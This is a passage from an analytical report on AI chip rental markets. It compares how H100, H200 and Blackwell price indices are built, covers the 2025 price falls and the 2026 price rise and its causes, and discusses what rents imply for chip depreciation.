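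Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, are the weakest explanation for the fall in prices. Cheah argues that companies stopped training models from scratch and adapted existing ones, such as Meta's Llama 3. Adapting a model usually takes one to four servers, while training one takes at least 16. He estimates that fewer than 50 teams still needed 16 or more H100 servers for training, and that there were more than 50 clusters of that size. But one-year contract prices had already fallen by about 21% by the time Meta released the largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. Open models also create demand for servers to run them. According to Patel and colleagues, the rental price of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, had been falling but rose briefly when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model in early 2025.

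A reader asked Cheah why demand for Blackwell was so strong if so few companies needed GPUs. Cheah replied that a few very rich buyers, including Microsoft and Meta, accounted for most of the orders. His argument therefore applies to the market for small and medium H100 clusters. Total spending on AI chips could keep growing without helping the owners of those clusters.

### How the price indices are built

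Until 2025, people following the market relied mostly on price lists and anecdotes. In May of that year, Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily H100 rental price index on Bloomberg terminals. The index draws on 3.5 million prices from rental platforms around the world and adjusts for differences between machines. It probably misses much of the contract market, because privately negotiated prices do not appear on platforms. Crosley reports that the index fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. The earlier figure predates the launch, so Silicon Data must have calculated it from older records.

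Ornn, a company that runs an exchange for computing time, bases its Compute Price Index only on completed transactions. These are better evidence than offers, which may find no takers. But the index tracks spot prices, so it can miss changes in the price of rentals lasting a year or more. Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, describes plans for futures based on the index, which would let companies insure themselves against price changes. Ornn has a commercial interest in both the index and the trades it is based on, as theCUBE's interview with its co-founder shows.

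SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and providers each month about the price of one-year H100 contracts, and publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) argues that the survey is more informative than posted prices because most rentals run for at least six months. The firm checks the answers against transactions, including some that it arranges itself, but outsiders cannot check them. The results also depend on whom the firm knows and what they choose to report. The one-year figures exclude the four- and five-year deals through which the big AI laboratories rent much of their capacity. The ranges are also wide. In October 2025 the range was $1.45 to $1.95, and the usual headline figure of $1.70 is its midpoint.

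SemiAnalysis also publishes an hourly composite, which gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. It now includes the contract survey, but the older values are probably closer to short-term prices, because SemiAnalysis previously published the same figures as the "Spot Selected Index". SemiAnalysis excludes any price that changes by an implausible amount. This keeps out errors, but it could also exclude a real price cut, such as a provider halving its price overnight.

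On-demand prices stay flat for long stretches and then change suddenly, even while demand changes every week. A provider normally leaves its price alone as utilization, the share of chips in use, rises and falls. It cuts the price only when too many chips sit idle, and raises it when the chips are fully booked and it expects them to stay that way. SemiAnalysis considers utilization the better guide to short-term demand, but providers rarely publish it.

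SemiAnalysis' two H100 price series moved in opposite directions in August 2025. The composite rose from $2.79 to $2.90, while the midpoint of the one-year contract range fell from $1.85 to $1.75. As late as July 2026, when it introduced its own H100 index, CF Benchmarks (2026) wrote that no single transparent reference price was widely established.

### The AWS cuts of 2025

AWS kept its H100 price at the launch level of $12.29 per GPU-hour until June 1, 2025, when it cut the price by 44%, to $6.88. AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) also lists cuts of up to 33% for the A100 and up to 26% for AWS's main H200 instance. Customers who committed to a term got lower prices on plans bought after June 4.

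AWS said that buying more servers let it negotiate lower prices from suppliers such as Nvidia, and that it was passing on the savings. Uptime Intelligence's *Cloud AI price cuts challenge dedicated deployments* (2025), which dates the announcement to July, adds other reasons. Customers wanted the new Blackwell machines, so AWS had to make the older ones more attractive. Amazon had built a system for sharing GPUs between its teams, which left fewer idle. Amazon could also accept a smaller margin on a larger volume, and neoclouds were charging less.

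The sizes of the cuts fit the last of these reasons best. AWS cut the H100's price more than the older A100's, the opposite of what we would expect if it had mainly been clearing out old chips. AWS also had the most room to cut the H100's price because it had charged so much at launch. The cuts widened the H100's price advantage per TFLOPS over the A100 from about 6% to about 22%.

Even so, $6.88 was well over twice what neoclouds typically charged. Uptime Intelligence calculated that the cuts lowered the average price of an H100 instance across hyperscalers and neoclouds by 11%, from $66 to $59. (It gives these as monthly prices, but they must be hourly prices for eight GPUs.) For owning servers to be cheaper than renting, a company now had to keep them busy 38% of the time, up from 33%.

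### Why published falls range from 23% to 88%

The largest reported fall in price comes from Cast AI's *GPU price report*. Cast AI, which sells software that moves customers' work to cheaper machines, tracked the spot price of AWS's eight-GPU H100 instance in one region, eu-north-1 in Stockholm. The price fell from $105.20 an hour in January 2024 to $12.16 in September 2025, or from $13.15 to $1.52 per GPU-hour.

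Until November 2024, the spot price in Stockholm was the same as the on-demand price, probably because AWS had no spare H100s there to sell at a discount. It then dropped to $57.86 in November and $22.78 in December. Most of the 88% fall therefore happened in those two months, when a normal spot discount first appeared. H100 rental prices in general fell much less.

| Source | Type of price | Period | Price per GPU-hour | Fall |
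|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data, in Crosley | Prices on rental platforms | September 2024 to June 2025 | $3.06 to $2.36 | 23% |
| SemiAnalysis survey | One-year contract, midpoint | Second half of 2023 to October 2025 | $2.98 to $1.70 | 43% |
| AWS | On-demand list price | May to June 2025 | $12.29 to $6.88 | 44% |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Mostly short-term | Second half of 2023 to October 2025 | $6.62 to $2.84 | 57% |
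| Crosley | Peak price to low end of later offers | Peak to December 2025 | $8.00 to $2.85 | 64% |
| Cast AI | AWS spot, Stockholm | January 2024 to September 2025 | $13.15 to $1.52 | 88% |

The estimates of the fall differ partly because they start at different dates. Silicon Data's figures begin in September 2024, after much of the fall had happened. Crosley starts from the $8 peak, which he dates to late 2024, though Cheah dates it much earlier. Crosley also uses the bottom of a range of $2.85 to $3.50 as his end price, and using the top would make the fall 56%.

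The type of price and the provider matter even more. Silicon Data's 23% fall covers roughly the period from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. Between those quarters, SemiAnalysis' composite fell by 25%, its on-demand prices by about 20% and its one-year contract prices by about 15%. Cast AI's Stockholm price fell by more than 80%. AWS's on-demand price did not fall until June 2025, the last month of the period, when it dropped by 44%.

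The 43% fall in contract prices is the most relevant figure for a company that rented H100s by the year. At the October 2025 low of $1.70 an hour, someone who bought a new H100 and rented it out around the clock would barely have broken even on Cheah's assumptions. Many people expected prices to fall further. Techzine covered Cast AI's findings that month in *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*, just before contract prices began to rise.

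## The rise in rental prices since October 2025

The price of a one-year H100 contract fell to a low of $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025, and most people in the market expected Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to push it lower. The price barely moved for three months, then rose. The midpoint of the monthly range that SemiAnalysis collects from buyers and sellers was about $1.78 in January 2026, $2.08 in February, $2.35 in March (38% above the October low) and $2.40 in April.

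By March many customers could not find chips at all. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Cloud companies had cut prices in 2025 to keep their chips in use, but now they could ask for longer contracts and larger payments up front.

AWS, which had cut its on-demand GPU prices in June 2025, raised the price of reserved blocks of H200s by 15% in January 2026.

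Short-term prices were still rising in early September. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), an article for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the H100 price in Ornn's index of completed rentals rose 22% in a month, from $2.69 to $3.28 on September 7. The price had moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within those 30 days, so comparing two other days could give a very different figure.

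Nebius then raised its on-demand prices from October 1, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The H100 went from $3.85 to $4.50, up 17%, and the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, went from $7.85 to $9.50, up 21%. The H200 and B200 rose by 20% and 19%.

### Why the price series disagree

SemiAnalysis' hourly composite price for an H100 did not show the spring rise. It was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, and it stayed within that range in the months between. The composite is the first column of a table on the firm's dashboard, and the contract prices that show the rise are in another column, headed "1y", so a reader who looked only at the first column would have missed it.

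The composite probably stayed flat because it draws heavily on posted prices, which seldom change. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April, so customers may not have been able to rent one at a posted price of $2.80.

How heavily the composite weights hyperscalers may also matter, because on-demand prices at neoclouds did rise. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the head of Silicon Data said those prices had risen 15 to 20% since January for the A100, H100 and B200 alike.

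The disagreement was even wider for Blackwell. The investor Tunguz reported that the B200's price on Ornn's index rose 114% in six weeks, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95. The starting figure looks too low to be typical. The B200 is much faster than the H100, but $2.31 is slightly less than the price of a one-year H100 contract that month. SemiAnalysis also found customers competing to pay $14 for spot B200s on AWS at about the same time. Some of the 114% rise was therefore probably Ornn's index catching up with prices that customers were already paying elsewhere.

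Published H100 rental prices in late 2026 ranged from $2.74 to $4.50 an hour. The October transaction and advertised prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the November price from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Source | Type of price | Date in 2026 | H100 price per GPU-hour |
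|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn, in 정 | Spot, completed rentals | September 7 | $3.28 |
| Nebius, in 钛媒体 | On-demand list price | From October 1 | $4.50 |
| EconoTimes | On demand, median of 36 advertised prices | October 12 to 18 | $3.53 |
| EconoTimes | Completed neocloud rentals | October 16 | $2.74 |
| EconoTimes | "Implied" price, payment type not given | November 28 | $2.95 |

The two mid-October measures differ by 29%, probably mostly because of their methods. The transaction index gives more weight to higher-volume rentals, so cheap sellers with many customers pull it down. The median of advertised prices counts an expensive listing as much as a cheap one, even if nobody rents at that price. The median was also provisional because the week had not ended.

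The September and October transaction prices are harder to reconcile. EconoTimes does not name its index, but reports that the price had risen 4.6% in 30 days, which implies a price of about $2.62 in mid-September. If this is Ornn's index, the H100's price fell by a fifth in little more than a week after September 7. If it is another index, two measures of completed rentals differed by about 20%. In either case, the market did not settle at $3.28.

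Most of the autumn rise was in newer chips. Ornn's H200 price rose from $4.56 on September 7 to $6.53 in late November, and its B200 price rose from $6.75 to $9.07. As far as these series can be compared, the H100 was no more expensive at the end of November than in early September, so articles about "GPU rental prices" can differ sharply depending on which chip they cover.

### How well the evidence supports a rise

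SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals and sells more detailed price data than it publishes, so it benefits from interest in the market. Silicon Data and Ornn support its account of rising prices, but both also sell data and have links to trading in computing time.

The increases at AWS and Nebius are better evidence. A provider with idle chips would lose customers by charging more, so these companies must have expected to keep their machines full at the higher prices. SemiAnalysis was also among the first to report that prices were cooling in November, which makes it less likely that the firm just exaggerates the market's strength.

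The price of one-year H100 rental contracts rose by about 40% between October 2025 and April 2026. The size of the rise is less certain than its direction because no other price series covers the same kind of rental over the same months.

### What pushed the price up

SemiAnalysis attributes most of the increase to demand, above all from AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and often run in large numbers at once. Its clearest evidence is the growth in Anthropic's annualized revenue, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion about a quarter later. Much of the demand came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Image and video generators and open-weight models also added to demand for chips.

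The firm also argues that rents could go much higher before customers cut back, because AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. This argument is weak because the only return the firm describes is its own staff's experience with the tools. Tunguz cites as another sign of demand that every major model release since September 2025 came just before or during a jump in the B200's price. But AI companies release models so often that many jumps would fall near a release by chance.

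The second proposed cause is the cost of new servers. In early 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. This raises the rent on H100s that are already running, without making them more expensive to operate, because it keeps competing machines off the market.

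Nebius' price list gives this explanation some independent support. The company also raised its prices for servers without GPUs, by 25% for the processor and 41% for memory. The memory increase was about twice as large as the increase for any of its GPUs.

New chips were also slow to reach customers. Customers who ordered a new Blackwell cluster in the spring had to wait until June or July. *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market*, a post from a company that lends to GPU owners, adds that hyperscalers had claimed Nvidia's Blackwell output through mid-2026, leaving little for other cloud companies. As late as September, 정 reported that companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell chips or their successors, Rubin chips, were turning to H100s. In late 2024, customers had instead moved from the H100 to Blackwell, and the H100's price fell.

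Finally, AI laboratories kept renting their old chips. SemiAnalysis heard of H100 contracts renewed at the same price agreed two or three years earlier, some of them for another four years. Chips on renewed contracts don't return to the one-year market, where smaller customers rent. That market is small compared with the laboratories' four- and five-year deals, so a modest number of renewals could raise its price sharply. This may be why the contract price rose by about a third in two months.

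Of the four causes, only demand can explain the rise on its own. Epoch AI finds that new computing capacity doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. JPMorgan estimates shipments of AI chips at 10.1 million in 2025 and 16.3 million in 2026, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Since rents rose while supply was growing this fast, demand at the old prices must have been growing faster. Expensive memory, late deliveries and renewals explain why supply did not grow more quickly and why the shortage was so severe for small customers. Renewals are also partly a result of demand, since laboratories would have let old chips go if they could have gotten enough new ones.

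### Signs of cooling in November

By this time SpaceX was renting out AI chips on a large scale, mainly to Anthropic and Google. In late November it cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12, according to a SemiAnalysis note that Parekh describes. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX began offering them for early 2027 at about $5. SemiAnalysis described "a broader pricing cooldown", and shares in CoreWeave and Nebius both fell 11% in a day.

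SpaceX's offers are weaker evidence of a glut than they appear. SpaceX had been charging far more than the market for small clusters, and the cut brought their prices down to what its largest customers already paid. The new prices were also close to Ornn's prices for completed rentals, which were $9.07 for the B200 and $10.87 for the B300. The $5 offer for H200s was 23% below Ornn's price, but an ordinary bulk discount could account for the whole difference. The offer was for a cluster of 50,000 chips, and until that week SpaceX's large customers had been paying 20 to 35% less than its small ones. Cailian Press, in a report that SpaceX资讯 (2026) reposted in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, instead took the low H200 price as a sign that SpaceX expected rents to fall.

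Ornn's index is better evidence. By November 23, the B300 was 24% below its mid-October peak, the H200 was 16% below its peak of November 11, and the B200 was 9% below its peak of November 8. The H200 and B200 soon began to recover, if the unnamed index in EconoTimes is comparable. In the week to November 28, that index showed the H200 rising 14.7% to $6.88 and the B200 rising 4.7% to $9.52. Only the B300 fell, to $10.85. At the end of November, the B300, which had been the most expensive chip, was therefore the only one whose price had clearly declined.

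More chips may have been about to become available to rent. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". In *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, also from The Information, brokers said that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers. Start-ups that had overcommitted did the same in 2024, when H100 prices were falling. New US rules also stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which could free those chips for American customers.

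Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, disputed that demand was weakening. Anthropic executives had told analysts that their agreement with SpaceX would not continue beyond mid-2027. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted far more capacity, and that Google wanted more too. Musk has a strong interest in saying this, because Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic may also be leaving for reasons that have little to do with total demand, such as cheaper chips elsewhere.

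JPMorgan expects chip shipments to grow another 43% in 2027, to 23.3 million, but forecasts of new data center capacity that year differ widely. In *Datacenters 2027*, a SemiAnalysis report, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) predict about 50 gigawatts and think chips could become the scarce item. The investor Brad Gerstner expected only about 25 gigawatts. If data centers open faster than chips arrive, owners will have more room for old chips and reason to keep them, but if fewer data centers open, owners might replace old chips to make room for new ones.

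### How long AI chips keep their value

Rents also affect an argument about how companies account for their chips. A company that buys a chip spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, which is called depreciation. Under the common straight-line method, a $30,000 chip adds $5,000 a year to expenses if it is expected to last six years, and $10,000 if it is expected to last three. Assuming a longer life makes profits look higher in the early years. In 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who bets on falling share prices, argued that the big technology companies were inflating their profits by assuming lives that were too long.

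A Princeton note from December 2025 treated low rents as a sign of weak demand for old chips. In October 2026, the venture capital firm a16z responded to this kind of argument by comparing Ornn's rents with six-year straight-line depreciation.

SemiAnalysis' contract prices allow a similar comparison, but the result depends heavily on the date. The one-year H100 price averaged about $2.98 in the second half of 2023. Two years later, at the October 2025 low, it was 57% of that, while a chip depreciated over six years would still have been on the books at 67% of its cost. By April 2026 the price had recovered to 81% and the book value had dropped to 58%. The comparison therefore supported the pessimists when the Princeton note appeared, but no longer did four months later.

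However, a chip loses value even if its rent doesn't fall, because it is worth what it will earn over the rest of its life. Ignoring interest and running costs, if the rent stayed constant for six years and then stopped, half the chip's earnings would remain after three years, as the straight-line schedule assumes. If the rent instead fell in a straight line to zero over the six years, only a quarter of the earnings would remain after three years, and the chip's book value would be twice what it was worth. The schedule is therefore justified only if the rent stays well above the straight line, as it did in April 2026, and customers keep renting the chip until the end of the sixth year.

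Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, argues that open-weight models keep older GPUs useful, though Ornn has a stake in whether they do. For a given level of ability, the cheapest such model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a closed model, which gives customers a reason to rent chips and run an open-weight model themselves. Cheah attributed part of the fall in H100 rents in 2024 to open-weight models, so their effect on prices seems to depend on whether they mainly reduce the need for training or add to everyday use.

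A year of higher rents is enough to reject the pessimists' strongest claim, that a new generation of chips makes the previous one nearly worthless within two or three years. Customers were still paying close to $3 an hour for H100s more than three years after the first deliveries, even with Blackwell widely in use. The increase is much weaker evidence about a chip's fifth and sixth years, because Nvidia released the H100 in September 2022 and even the oldest ones are only starting their fifth year. Rents also rose during a shortage, so they are a poor guide to what an old chip will earn once customers can get new ones.

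Long contracts are a better guide to those later years, but the evidence from them is mixed. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, based on Silicon Data's forward prices, that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some companies would pay extra to guarantee access to chips. By October, longer contracts were much cheaper among the largest deals. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared data center companies' annual revenue per megawatt of AI computing. CoreWeave earned about $40 million on contracts of three to six months, and IREN, a smaller cloud company, earned over $20 million on three-year contracts. Five-year contracts brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million.

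Cloud companies accept part of that discount because they can borrow more cheaply against a five-year contract, and some of the contracts may date from before rents rose. But companies that expected rents of $40 million a year to last would be unlikely to sign for a quarter of that. Building a megawatt of capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years. At short-term rents, an owner could recover the full construction cost in less than 18 months, before running expenses, and income from a sixth year would matter little. At $9.7 million a year, five years of rent would roughly cover construction and leave little or nothing for running the machines, so any profit would have to come from what the chips earn afterwards.
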